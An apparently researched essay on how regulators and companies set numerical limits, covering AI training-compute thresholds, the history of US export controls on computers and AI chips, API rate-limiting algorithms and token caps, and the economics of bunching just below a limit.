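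Whether distillation is an objection to the compute filter depends on what regulators are looking for. The filter catches a large teacher model, and tests of the teacher should reveal a new danger before it reaches any student. But the filter misses the student, which is cheaper to run and, if the developer releases its parameters, easy to copy and strip of safeguards. Transformer's defence covers only the first appearance of a dangerous capability and deliberately leaves aside its later spread to smaller models. Distillation is no objection to that limited defence, but a law meant to prevent harm also has to deal with the spread.

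Reasoning training is a problem mainly for models that start just below the limit, especially when a second company does the training. The European count included private synthetic data, but the US count did not. Reward models are probably the least serious omission, because a company that can afford an expensive one usually has a large model to train with it.

All this assumes that new dangers appear first in models with a lot of counted compute. That was reasonable in 2024, when the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute, according to Transformer. The Claude models below $10^{26}$ show that it no longer holds for the US limit. The EU's limit of $10^{25}$ may still catch most of these models, so the filter defence is much stronger for that limit than for the US one, which is ten times higher.

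Transformer anticipated part of this problem and suggested also counting reinforcement learning or inference, or covering any model about as capable as those above the limit. Reinforcement learning is already counted, and inference would add too little to the total. Covering models by capability could work, and the EU has a similar rule. A model that matches the capabilities of the most advanced models falls in the systemic-risk class whatever its training compute, and the Commission can also designate models itself. But somebody has to notice such a model first. Caputo expects the $10^{25}$ figure to matter more in practice than the law's wording implies, because officials with limited staff need a definite cut-off.

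### Why a new number cannot close a gap

Lowering a limit $x^*$ extends it to models with a smaller $x$, but still does not measure $u$. Astra is the clearest case because its training compute is the same in both test setups, so no limit on training compute can cover the more capable setup without also covering the other.

A lower limit can catch a distilled student, but it also catches every other model trained with as much compute. If students need 3% of their teacher's compute, as DistilBERT did, then catching the students of a $10^{25}$ FLOP teacher takes a limit of $3 \times 10^{23}$. That limit would also catch one of the Commission's own examples, a language model with only 1.7 billion parameters that took $3.7 \times 10^{23}$. It would be close to $10^{23}$, the rough mark at which a model counts as general-purpose, which Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still gave as current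 in July. Regulators would then be testing nearly every general-purpose model, an expense the compute threshold was supposed to avoid.

The Epoch AI and DeepMind writers draw the same distinction between drift and coverage. If better pre-training methods were the only change, they say, legislators could keep up by adjusting the threshold periodically. But the sources of capability have changed too, and nobody knows how much each one contributes. If a regulator weighted operations differently, counting one operation of reasoning training as, say, 20 of pre-training, the right weight would vary by model, because reasoning training achieves more with a stronger base model and a better reward model.

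Even a much better measure of pre-training does not count the capability a model gains afterward. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of prediction error calculated from the loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support the idea but think post-training alone may be enough to turn existing pre-trained models into an AI that matches the best human AI researchers. They also point out that perplexity can be gamed, since a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable.

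Changing the unit can count more of the missing computing. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping the share of a company's computing that goes to capabilities research, at 15% in their main example. The cap would presumably cover computing used for teacher models, reward models and failed experiments, which the European rules don't count toward any one model's total. It still wouldn't cover the computing that customers use on a finished model.

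The Commission seems more likely to begin with the compute threshold than with the criteria for systemic risk, which could cover a capable model that took little compute to train. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note from February that listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities and gave the criteria lower priority.

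## Export limits on computers and chips: what happened each time the unit changed

The United States restricts exports of powerful computers and chips, and since 1991 it has changed the unit of the limit several times. Officials want to stop countries such as China and Russia from using American machines to design nuclear weapons and missiles or, more recently, to train AI models with military uses. A company needs a licence from the Commerce Department to sell those countries a computer or chip above the limit.

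### Millions of theoretical operations per second

In 1991 the department began to rate computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. The score measured raw speed but, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), not a machine's actual performance on a given task.

The calculation started with the highest rate $R$ at which a processor could handle numbers of a given length, and adjusted it for the length $W$ in bits:

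$T = R\left(\frac{1}{3} + \frac{W}{96}\right)$.

A 64-bit operation counted in full, a 32-bit operation as two-thirds and a 16-bit operation as half. The processor's score was its best result across all word lengths. If several processors shared a memory, the first counted in full and each of the others at 75%.

According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), the fastest mass-market processors scored between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) in August 2000. A machine with eight 4,000-MTOPS processors would score 25,000, because the first counted in full and the other seven counted at 75%. That month the president set the limit for China, Russia and some 50 other countries at 28,000, because the government expected eight-processor machines scoring about 26,000 to be widely available within months.

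In January 1996 the limit for the same group was 7,000 for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military ones. It later rose to 85,000, then to 190,000 in January 2002. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports seven revisions since 1993, which together raised the limit almost a thousandfold.

The danger of a machine of a given speed had not fallen nearly as much. A 2001 Energy Department report concluded that computers with an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS would be of significant use to China's nuclear weapons designers. The Defense Department met 98% of its military computing needs with machines at or below 190,000 MTOPS. But refusing a licence now prevented less harm, because a buyer could increasingly get a similar machine elsewhere. Defense officials told GAO that the 190,000 figure was based on the market and what the government thought it could control, rather than the computers' military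 uses.

The figure was premature even as a judgement about the market. The president's report named ten companies that would sell 32-processor servers with scores near 190,000 MTOPS in early 2002, but when GAO checked that May, only Unisys was making one. The old limit had also placed little burden on exporters. In 2001 they applied for only 16 licences at or above 85,000 MTOPS, and Commerce approved all but one.

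### Linking cheap machines together

The limit applied to each computer, so a buyer could import many slower machines without a licence and connect them into a cluster. By 1999 people had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from ordinary parts, two and a half times the limit the president set the following year. Linking the machines added only 10–30% to their cost, and the necessary software was widely available. No new limit could close this coverage gap, because buyers could still link machines that fell below it.

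The gap mattered more for some tasks than for others. An analysis by Lawrence Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, found that clusters performed up to about a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel computers. Clusters suited problems that could be split into separate parts, but not all problems could be, and clusters took more labour to run. In October 2001 a Defense Department analysis concluded that a cluster was not comparable to a single high-performance machine.

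GAO argued in 2000 that clusters had made the limit ineffective. In 2002 it objected that a higher limit would give countries computers they had struggled to build themselves. These positions are compatible if clusters could do much military work but not all of it. The 2002 objection is still a reason to control large single machines, as long as regulators can use the unit to distinguish them from ordinary ones.

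MTOPS was a poor measure of performance. It ignored how fast a computer fetched data from memory, and actual performance could differ from the score by a factor of two. GAO listed several possible replacements. Counting processors would avoid the need for a new limit whenever chips got faster, but the industry could not agree on what a processor was. A standard speed test would measure real work, but designers could tune their machines to it. Defense officials were also considering the rate at which data moves between processor and memory, a measure that Commerce adopted for AI chips in 2026.

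### Adjusted peak performance

In April 2006 Commerce replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance (APP). The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, gave its reasons in *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). It said the old formula counted short operations that cheap processors had come to perform very quickly for sound and video, which could make an ordinary computer look twice as capable at scientific work as it was. The formula also underrated vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers and were especially useful for weapons research.

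The new formula counts only additions and multiplications on numbers of at least 64 bits:

$\text{APP} = \sum_i w_i R_i$,

where $R_i$ is the peak rate of processor $i$ in trillions of operations a second, and $w_i$ is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. The limit was 0.75. A vector machine reached it at about 0.83 trillion operations a second and an ordinary one at 2.5 trillion.

The 2006 measure, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), corrected the ranking of single machines but left out clusters, because its formula excludes processors connected by an ordinary network. It also scored any processor that could not handle 64-bit numbers as zero. That was sensible in 2006, because nuclear simulations need high precision. Developers later found that they could train AI models with numbers of 16 bits or fewer, so a very fast AI chip could have a low APP.

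The new unit also came with a looser limit. For some minor thresholds, officials found a chip that scored at the old limit and calculated its APP. They chose the main limit differently, partly by looking at the clusters China already had. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) reports that Commerce had licensed 29 computers under extensive conditions since 2002, and that all but one of them would now need no licence. The agencies could not document why they chose 0.75. MTOPS and APP rank machines differently, so no exact conversion could have made the relaxation obvious.

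The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate export controls, then resumed raising the limit, now measured in APP. It did so at its December 2009 meeting, according to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*, and again in December 2015, according to Visual Compliance's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation*.

### The two-part test of October 2022

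By 2022 a single chip could match processing speeds that had once required a supercomputer, as the law firm DLA Piper (2022) noted. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) therefore introduced a limit for individual chips sold to China. It had two parts, and a chip needed a licence only if it met both:

- Its operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits, came to at least 4,800.
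- It could exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips, not counting ordinary working memory.

Because the formula multiplied the number of operations by their bit length, 300 trillion 16-bit operations and 600 trillion 8-bit operations both scored 4,800. Short operations, which the 2006 formula had excluded, counted again.

The second part, on connection speed, addressed the old problem of clusters. Developers train a large AI model on thousands of chips that constantly exchange intermediate results, so a chip with slow connections is less useful for this. Nvidia's A100 met both parts. Its 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second give it a score of 4,992, and its main links carry 600 gigabytes a second.

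Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing speed as the A100 but links of only 400 gigabytes a second. It then made the H800, a Chinese version of the newer and much faster H100. The H800 scored about 15,800 for processing, more than three times the limit, but it needed no licence because its links also ran at 400 gigabytes a second.

Slower links between chips made large training runs harder, but engineers could compensate by arranging the work so that the chips communicated less. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. Designing the A800 and H800 to meet the export limit was therefore a way of gaming it, since the chips kept most of their value for training.

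The 2022 test covered only chips that reached both its processing and bandwidth limits, so a chip with slow links was exempt however fast it processed data. Requiring both was as much a flaw as the choice of bandwidth. The SEC's large-trader rule, by contrast, applies when a trader reaches either of its two limits.

### Performance density

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) removed bandwidth from the test. The score was now called total processing performance (TPP), and a TPP of 4,800 was enough on its own to require a licence. Export Compliance Daily quotes the bureau's explanation that some chips below the 2022 limits were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications.

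Dropping bandwidth left an obvious way round the limit. A company could replace one restricted chip with several smaller ones that together did the same work. The law firm Baker McKenzie describes the second new measure, performance density, as a response to this:

$D = \text{TPP}/A$,

where $A$ is the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres, counting only parts made with modern, non-flat transistors. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 falls in the most restricted class if its density is 5.92 or more.

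The A100 has 826 square millimetres of silicon, so its density is 4,992/826, or 6.04. Cutting it into equal pieces would not change the density:

| | TPP | Area (mm²) | Density | In the most restricted class? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole A100 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.04 | Yes |
| Half | 2,496 | 413 | 6.04 | Yes |
| Third | 1,664 | 275 | 6.04 | Yes |
| Quarter | 1,248 | 207 | 6.04 | No, TPP below 1,600 |

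A buyer could still use quarters, but would need four times as many chips and a great deal more wiring between them.

A second class covers less powerful data-centre chips, those with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, has a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, so it falls just below the TPP limit of the first group and the density limit of the second. Nvidia made it from the same 814-square-millimetre piece of silicon as the H100, with much of the processing disabled. A chip with that TPP needs an area of more than 740 square millimetres to keep its density below 3.2, so the manufacturer has to use a lot of expensive silicon for little processing.

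Factories that make chips from other companies' designs may not know how fast a chip will run. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) therefore gives them a cruder warning sign, which is more than 50 billion transistors together with high-bandwidth memory. A factory that sees both should assume the chip probably needs a licence unless it can establish otherwise.

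### Training and everyday running

TPP is a good guide to how useful a chip is for training, which is mostly arithmetic. The H100 has 6.7 times the TPP of the H20. If both run at the same fraction of their top speed, a training run needs 6.7 times as many H20s as H100s to finish in the same time.

When a model is in everyday use, a chip typically has to read all the model's parameters from memory to write each token of an answer, and this often takes longer than the arithmetic. The H20 has 15% of the standard H100's processing power, but it can read 4,000 gigabytes a second, compared with about 3,350 for the H100. If the parameters take up 70 gigabytes, the H20 could write at most 57 tokens a second for a single user (4,000/70) and the H100 at most 48.

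With many users at once, a chip can read the parameters once for all of them, so arithmetic matters more and the H100 regains its advantage. Reading a long document also depends mainly on arithmetic. Reinforcement learning needs both fast arithmetic and fast memory, because the model has to write many answers during training. A limit on TPP therefore restricts training models more than running them, and some forms of training more than others.

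| Measure | What it tracks best | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| MTOPS | Peak speed of one machine | Memory speed, clusters built after sale |
| APP | High-precision scientific work | Short operations, networked machines |
| TPP and its 2022 forerunner | Arithmetic in AI training | Memory speed, number of chips |
| Chip-to-chip bandwidth | Training across many chips | Work that needs little communication |
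| Performance density | Processing packed into a given area of silicon | Memory speed, very small chips |
| Memory bandwidth | Writing answers in everyday use | Most of the arithmetic in training |

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or the bandwidth of its links to other chips. The government began granting licences for the H20 that August.

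### The January 2026 rule on sales to China

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that the US would allow sales to China of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X in return for a 25% fee, according to JD Supra (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. Exporters still need a licence, but officials now judge applications case by case instead of presuming they should be refused. To qualify for case-by-case review, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

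Adding memory bandwidth partly closes the gap that the H20 exposed. The definition also stops manufacturers from omitting bandwidth by relabelling it. If a chip reaches some of its memory through its links to other chips, the manufacturer must count that bandwidth as either memory bandwidth or link bandwidth. But the rule sets no maximum for link bandwidth, which exporters only have to report.

The new limits are far looser. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, the same as the H800 that the 2023 rule had stopped, and faster memory than the H20. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory bandwidth of 6,000, and the new limits are just above both figures. The government wrote these limits to fit existing chips, after years in which Nvidia had designed chips to fit the limits. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, argued in a bureau statement (Bureau of Industry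 and Security, 2026) that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. That is a reason to tolerate more risk, and is unrelated to how well the unit tracks risk.

Some of the conditions make it harder to design chips around the limit. According to its summary, the rule applies the new policy only to chips already on sale in the US when the rule appeared, so a company cannot create a special version just under 21,000. Exporters must explain any change to a chip's specifications since its launch. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, whereas the 2022 rule relied on the highest figures in the manufacturer's brochures.

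The rule also limits quantity, which none of the earlier measures did. The combined TPP of a product's exports to China may not exceed half the combined TPP of the units the company has shipped to US customers since launch. Every unit of a given chip has the same TPP, so China can receive at most one chip for every two shipped to US customers. The permitted number grows with US sales, and each product has its own allowance, so the rule sets no fixed limit on the total computing power that China may buy.

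### Whether the new units improved the controls

Each new unit corrected a fault that officials could identify in the previous one. APP stopped giving cheap processors scores as high as those of weapons-research machines, and the 2022 measure counted AI chips again. The 2023 change had the clearest measurable effect. The best Nvidia chip that Chinese buyers could get without a licence had a TPP of about 15,800 before the change and 2,368 (the H20) afterwards, a cut of 85%.

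Nvidia had a new product just under the limit each time, but that is a failure of the limit only if the harm stays high. For training, the H20 mostly complied with the rule's purpose, because it did much less of the work that officials feared. For everyday use of trained models, it came closer to gaming the rule, since the count the rule limited fell by 85% while performance for a single user did not fall. The limit failed much more seriously with the A800, because slower links between chips reduced its value for training far less than officials had assumed.

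The evidence for steady improvement is weaker before 2022. Officials repeatedly raised the MTOPS limit to keep up with the market, and when they changed the unit in 2006, nearly all the machines they had recently been licensing no longer needed a license. The better unit could not make up for a limit they had chosen mainly by what they thought they could still control. The 2026 rule again combined a fuller set of measures with a much higher limit.

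None of the units measures what a buyer can do with a large number of chips. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security asked for proposals that would come closer. One example was a sealed set of up to 256 AI chips that could exchange data freely within the set, but could send data out or take it in at no more than one gigabyte a second. Buyers could run models and train small ones, but could not easily join sets together for a large training run. At 40% of top speed, 256 H100s would take about three years to perform $10^{25}$ operations, the EU's threshold for training compute. With chips ten times as fast, the same set would need less than four months, so the 256-chip limit would also have to come down as chips improved.

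## Rate and token caps: what a time window lets through

The proposed limit of one gigabyte a second on data leaving a sealed set of chips applies to a flow, as the $10,000 cash-reporting threshold applies to a day's transactions. Companies that sell access to AI models also limit flows, such as how many requests a customer's software may send in a minute and how much text the model may read or write for that customer. Such a cap needs a *window*, the period over which the company counts, and a method of counting. Because these differ, two companies that both advertise 100 requests a minute can let through very different amounts.

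According to *Rate limits*, Anthropic's developer guide, the caps exist to reduce misuse and manage capacity. OpenAI gives the same two reasons and also wants to stop one heavy user from slowing the service for everyone else. The caps therefore target several harms, which don't all grow with the same quantity.

### Fixed windows and the boundary problem

The simplest method is a fixed window, which counts each customer's requests, refuses any beyond the hundredth, and resets the count at the start of each minute. A customer can then stay within the cap while sending 200 requests in two seconds, 100 in the last second of one minute and 100 in the first second of the next. Scrimba's programming tutorial *Sliding window algorithms* explains that the problem comes from dividing time into blocks.

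A cap of 100 requests per clock minute can let through 200 in quick succession if they arrive on either side of a minute boundary. How much this matters depends on how quickly the harm builds up. An hour that starts halfway through a minute touches 61 clock minutes, so at most 6,100 requests can pass during it instead of 6,000. That excess of less than 2% would barely affect a monthly bill. A server may fail, though, if it can absorb a burst of 100 requests but not 200.

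Customers also learn when the count restarts. Upstash, which publishes rate-limiting software, warns that many users may send requests at the same time whenever a new window opens. The reset can then cause the kind of surge the cap is supposed to prevent.

Long windows can also lock people out. In *Rate Limiting, Cells, and GCRA*, Brandur describes using a testing tool to send 5,000 requests, the whole hourly allowance, to GitHub, a site where programmers store code. The next window was still 51 minutes away.

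### Counting over a window that moves

A *sliding log* removes the boundary. The computer records when it accepts each request, and it rejects a new one if it has already accepted 100 in the past 60 seconds. No 60-second period can contain more than 100 accepted requests, whenever it starts.

The log takes a lot of memory. Desgats's *How we built rate limiting capable of scaling to millions of domains* describes this problem at Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for websites. Under a cap of 5,000 requests an hour, the log may hold 5,000 timestamps for a single client. At eight bytes each, a million such clients would need 40 gigabytes. The computer also has to consult the log at every request. ClassDojo's *Even Better Rate Limiting* (2021) reports that this method slowed the education company's system until requests queued up and timed out.

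ClassDojo replaced its log with a *weighted sliding counter*, which needs only two numbers per client. Cloudflare had rejected the log as too costly and built its system on the same kind of counter. If $P$ is the count for the previous minute, $C$ the count so far in the current minute, and $f$ the fraction of the current minute that has passed, the estimated number of requests in the past 60 seconds is

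$E = P(1-f) + C$.

In Desgats's example, the cap is 50 requests per minute. The client sent 42 requests in the previous minute and 18 in the first 15 seconds of the current one. The estimate is $42 \times 0.75 + 18 = 49.5$, so one more request would exceed the cap.

The formula assumes that the previous minute's requests arrived at an even pace. Suppose the cap is 100 and a customer sends 100 requests in the last second of a minute. Fifteen seconds into the next minute, the formula counts only 75 of them, so the computer accepts another 25, although the first 100 are all less than a minute old. By the end of that minute, the customer can have sent nearly 100 requests on top of the first 100. The estimate can also be too strict. If the first 100 requests came in the first second of the previous minute, they are all more than a minute old fifteen seconds into the next one, but the formula still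 counts 75.

Cloudflare tested the method on 400 million requests from 270,000 sources. It handled 0.003% of the requests wrongly, or about 12,000. It let through three sources that were over the cap, each by less than 15%, and blocked none that were under it. The test is good evidence about ordinary traffic, but presumably few of these clients were timing their requests to suit the formula, so it is weak evidence about the worst case.

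### Permits in a bucket

A *token bucket* limits bursts and the long-run rate separately. A token here is a permit to send something, not a unit of the text that AI models read and write. The bucket holds at most $b$ permits, and new ones arrive at a steady rate of $r$ a second until it is full. Each request uses one permit. If the bucket is empty, the computer refuses the request or makes it wait.

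At the start of any period of $T$ seconds, the bucket holds at most $b$ permits, and at most $rT$ more arrive during the period. The number of requests that can pass is therefore

$n \le b + rT$.

*Specification of the Controlled-Load Network Element Service* (Wroclawski, 1997) made this bound part of an internet standard, but for bytes of data instead of requests.

A token bucket that holds 100 permits and refills at 100 a minute can let through 200 requests in a minute. A customer who has been idle can send 100 at once and another 100 over the next minute as permits arrive. The largest two-second burst is 103 requests, compared with 200 under a fixed window. To guarantee at most 100 requests in any minute, the company could use a bucket of 10 permits that refills at 90 a minute, but then nobody could send more than 10 requests at once, and a steady user would get only 90 a minute.

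| Method | Stored for each customer | Most requests in two seconds | Most requests in any 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed window | One count | 200 | 200 |
| Sliding log | Up to 100 times | 100 | 100 |
| Weighted sliding counter | Two counts | 103 | Just under 200 |
| Token bucket, 100 permits, refill of 100 a minute | One time | 103 | 200 |
| Token bucket, 10 permits, refill of 90 a minute | One time | 13 | 100 |

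The best method depends on the harm. According to *Rate Limiting Strategies*, the guide to a software library called limits, fixed windows suit cases where speed and low memory use are critical and an occasional burst is acceptable. An operator can control both bursts and long-run use by applying two token buckets at once. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a textbook chapter, describes pairing a small bucket that refills quickly, which limits the peak rate, with a large one that refills slowly, which limits the average rate.

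### A week-long window at Let's Encrypt

Let's Encrypt, which provides free security certificates to more than 550 million websites, changed its method after years of trouble with long windows. In 2015 it began to cap the number of certificates per week for each registered domain, such as example.co.uk. Frank (2025), in *Scaling Our Rate Limits to Prepare for a Billion Active Certificates*, reports that most of its windows eventually lasted a week, and that users could exhaust their allowance in moments by repeating the same request. They then had to wait days. The cap over-triggered because a brief software fault does far less than a week's worth of damage.

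Each check counted recent requests by searching database tables, and by 2023 the checks were also endangering the databases that the limits were supposed to protect.

The replacement is a form of token bucket that stores only one value per customer, the time the next request is due. Suppose the limit is one request a second and customers may run up to two seconds ahead of schedule. Three requests sent together move the due time to three seconds from now. A fourth would be three seconds early, so the computer refuses it, but would accept it one second later. After the switch, operations on the main database fell by 80%.

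The 2015 cap counted only certificates that Let's Encrypt issued, so failed orders used server time without adding to the count. A better counting method did not reduce this load. Nearly half of all attempts to order a certificate came from software that almost never succeeded, often because a domain had expired. In late 2024 the organisation began counting consecutive failures and pausing the software responsible.

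### Requests, text and money

Anthropic uses the token bucket algorithm to cap each customer's requests, input tokens (text the model reads) and output tokens (text it writes). A customer who reaches any of the three caps has to wait. On Start, the lowest standard tier, the caps for Claude Opus 5.5 are 4,000 requests, 2 million input tokens and 400,000 output tokens a minute. A customer who sent all 4,000 requests could get an average of only 100 output tokens per answer, about a short paragraph, so for most uses a customer reaches a token cap first.

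With very short exchanges, customers reach the request cap first. In OpenAI's example, 20 requests of 100 tokens each use up a cap of 20 requests a minute but only 2,000 of the 150,000 tokens allowed. Both counts are useful because even a short request takes some work. Network engineers deal with the same problem. Wroclawski's standard counts every packet below a minimum size as that size, and a Linux manual page hosted by Arch Linux explains that even an empty packet occupies the connection for some time.

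If a customer sends the same long document repeatedly, Anthropic can keep a processed copy, called a cache, and most of its models' input caps don't count cached text. When 80% of the input comes from the cache, a cap of 2 million tokens lets through 10 million. The exemption makes sense if the cap is meant to limit server load, since Anthropic charges only a fraction of the normal price for cached text, which suggests that processing it takes much less work. But the count in this example is only a fifth of what the model has read.

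The companies also count output differently. Anthropic counts the tokens a model generates. OpenAI counts either an estimate based on the length of the request or the customer's maximum answer length, whichever is larger. A customer who sets a maximum of 4,000 tokens and gets a 200-token answer has used at least 4,000 tokens of the cap. OpenAI's count is available before the model starts generating, but it can overstate the load.

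Anthropic also caps what each customer may spend in a fixed window, the calendar month, at $500 on the Start tier. Anthropic lists Claude Opus 4.7 at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, so a customer using the full per-minute allowance of both would spend $20 a minute and reach the monthly cap in 25 minutes. Access then stops until the first day of the next month unless the customer obtains a higher limit. At the turn of the month, the same customer could spend $1,000 in 50 minutes. That hardly matters for a cap meant to prevent unexpected bills, since each month's bill is still $500 and the per-minute caps protect the servers.

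### What a text token measures

The number of tokens in a text depends on the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Anthropic changed its tokenizer when it released Opus 4.7 in April 2026, and said that the same input could produce 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens. At the upper end, a cap of 2 million tokens allows 26% less text than before. Anthropic's *Token counting* puts the increase at roughly 30% for the company's current Fable and Mythos models, compared with models before Opus 4.7.

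Willison (2026), in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, released a tool that lets customers measure the change by counting the tokens in the same text under different models. The investor Tunguz quotes Willison as finding 1.46 times as many tokens, so a fixed cap would allow almost a third less text. Tunguz also reports that Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, acknowledged that Anthropic had raised rate limits "to make up for it", which rescaled the cap.

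Whether the cap needed raising depends on what it was meant to limit. If the old and new models use about the same amount of computing per token, a text that takes 30% more tokens also takes about 30% more computing. The old cap would then still have tracked server load, but it would have allowed less text. Raising it restored customers' old text allowance but let them put more load on the servers.

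Anthropic's Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 share a single token allowance, although the tokenizer changed with 4.7. The same document therefore uses up more of the allowance when a customer sends it to 4.7 or 4.8.

The amount of useful work in a token also changes. Opus 4.7 splits a given text into more tokens than Opus 4.6 and thinks for longer on hard problems, but Anthropic reports that it used tokens more efficiently on an internal coding test. Tokens per page can therefore rise while tokens per task fall, though the test may not represent ordinary conversations, and Anthropic advises customers to measure their own use.

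In a hypothetical case, an old model needs 10,000 tokens for a task and a new one needs 5,000, even though the new model's tokenizer splits the same text into more tokens. A cap of 100,000 tokens a minute allows 10 tasks a minute with the old model and 20 with the new one. If the harm the cap targets depends on completed tasks, the unchanged cap has become looser, as limits on training compute did.

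Anthropic's caps only partly reflect these differences between models. On the Start tier, Opus 5.5 and the smaller Haiku 5.5 have identical caps, so customers can complete far more hard tasks with Opus than with Haiku. Fable 5.2 has a quarter of their token allowance. Anthropic doesn't explain why, though a higher running cost or a greater risk of misuse could be the reason.

### One customer's cap and everyone's total use

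A cap on each customer does not fix the total. If $N$ customers each have a bucket of size $b$ that refills at rate $r$, together they can send up to

$N(b + rT)$

requests in a period of length $T$. Doubling the number of customers doubles what the caps allow, as doubling the number of workshops doubled the fire risk in the solvent town. Ten thousand customers with the Start allowance for Opus 5.5 could together ask for about 4 billion output tokens a minute if they all sustained their full rate. A company can promise more than its servers could deliver at once only because customers seldom all reach their caps together.

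Providers therefore watch how fast use is growing as well as how high it is. A surge can overload servers before the operator can add capacity, even if the same level of use would be harmless after a gradual rise. Anthropic's ramp limits let a customer exceed its recent peak by only a set step each minute. OpenAI advises customers who have reached a million input tokens a minute to grow by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. At that pace, a tenfold increase takes about an hour and a half. Some proposed laws would similarly cap the speed of AI progress itself instead of its level.

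A company also has to decide whose use to add together. Anthropic sets its caps per organisation, and OpenAI sets them per organisation and per project, but thousands of people may use an app through one organisation's account. The cap limits their combined use and can't show whether one person accounts for most of it. OpenAI therefore advises businesses to set daily, weekly or monthly limits per user. Anthropic lets an organisation divide its allowance among workspaces so that one team can't use all of it.

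Let's Encrypt set its cap per registered domain because domains cost money, which makes them hard to acquire in large numbers. Its service is free and does not ask for contact details, so a cap per person would have been difficult to enforce. Anthropic starts some new customers on lower limits and raises those limits as the customers build up a history, partly to prevent fraud and abuse.

### Load, cost and misuse

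The token is a good unit for measuring server load and cost because a longer answer takes more computing. A company can correct for most of the exceptions by giving input and output separate caps, exempting cached text, and counting requests as well as tokens. OpenAI has a separate limit for requests with very long inputs. Load and cost per token still differ between models, but the company knows what each model costs to run and can set a cap for each.

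The harm from misuse does not reliably increase with the amount of text. Most answers carry no risk, while a short answer to a dangerous question can do as much damage as a long one. The Start tier allows Opus 5.5 to produce 400,000 output tokens a minute, which is 800 times the length of a 500-token answer. A cap low enough to block a dangerous answer of that length would also block almost every useful answer, so no cap can separate the two. This is an inference, since neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives figures on how much misuse their caps prevent.

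For this kind of misuse, providers also use controls that depend on what a customer asks and can apply to the first request as well as the thousandth. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 with safeguards that detect and block requests for prohibited or high-risk cybersecurity work. Fable 5 has classifiers (programs that sort requests by type) that can decline a single request (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*). Anthropic also keeps data from its Fable models for 30 days by default for safety monitoring (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2*).

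The best argument for caps is that some misuse does its damage through volume. Cloudflare's customers use rate limits to protect login pages from attackers who try one password after another. Trying a million passwords takes 17 minutes at 1,000 guesses a second, but 139 days at five guesses a minute, which gives the site's owner plenty of time to notice. Here each extra request adds to the expected harm, so the number of requests is a reasonable index variable.

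The same reasoning applies to AI models when someone wants to produce spam or fraudulent messages in bulk, or needs many attempts to get one success. But the caps only help if they are low relative to the harm. At Opus 4.7's prices, a spending cap of $500 a month pays for 20 million output tokens, ignoring input costs, which is enough for 100,000 messages of 200 tokens. The per-minute cap alone would allow about 17 billion tokens in a 30-day month, so the spending cap restricts bulk abuse far more. The Scale tier's spending cap is $200,000 because some legitimate businesses need that much.

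A cap can also flag users it wouldn't stop by itself. OpenAI suggests that businesses consider a manual review for anyone who exceeds their limit. A reviewer can look at the person's requests, and may find a spammer or a customer with a lot of documents to translate.

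## Splitting and timing: evidence on behaviour around a limit

A customer can stay within a rate cap by sending 100 requests just before it resets and 100 just after. People respond to other limits in similar ways. They split a large amount into pieces that each fall below the limit, or they reduce it only on the day it is counted. Both can produce *bunching*, an excess of cases just within a limit.

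### How economists measure bunching

If a limit had no effect, the number of cases would usually change smoothly with size. Economists therefore estimate what the distribution would have looked like without the limit. They leave out the cases close to it, fit a smooth curve to the rest, and extend the curve across the gap. If $n_j$ is the observed number of cases in size band $j$ and $\hat{n}_j$ is the number on the curve, the excess is

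$B = \sum_j (n_j - \hat{n}_j)$,

added up over the bands just below the limit.

In an invented example, a bank subject to the $10,000 reporting limit sorts a month's cash deposits by size.

| Size of deposit | Observed | Smooth curve | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $7,000–8,000 | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| $8,000–9,000 | 310 | 270 | +40 |
| $9,000–10,000 | 390 | 240 | +150 |
| $10,000–11,000 | 110 | 210 | −100 |
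| $11,000–12,000 | 130 | 180 | −50 |
| $12,000–13,000 | 150 | 150 | 0 |

Those two bands below the limit hold 190 more deposits than the curve predicts, an excess of 37%. Only 150 deposits are missing just above the limit. If customers had only trimmed their deposits, the two numbers would match. Splitting could explain the other 40, because a customer who turns one deposit of $18,000 into two of $9,000 adds two deposits below the limit and removes one from well above it.

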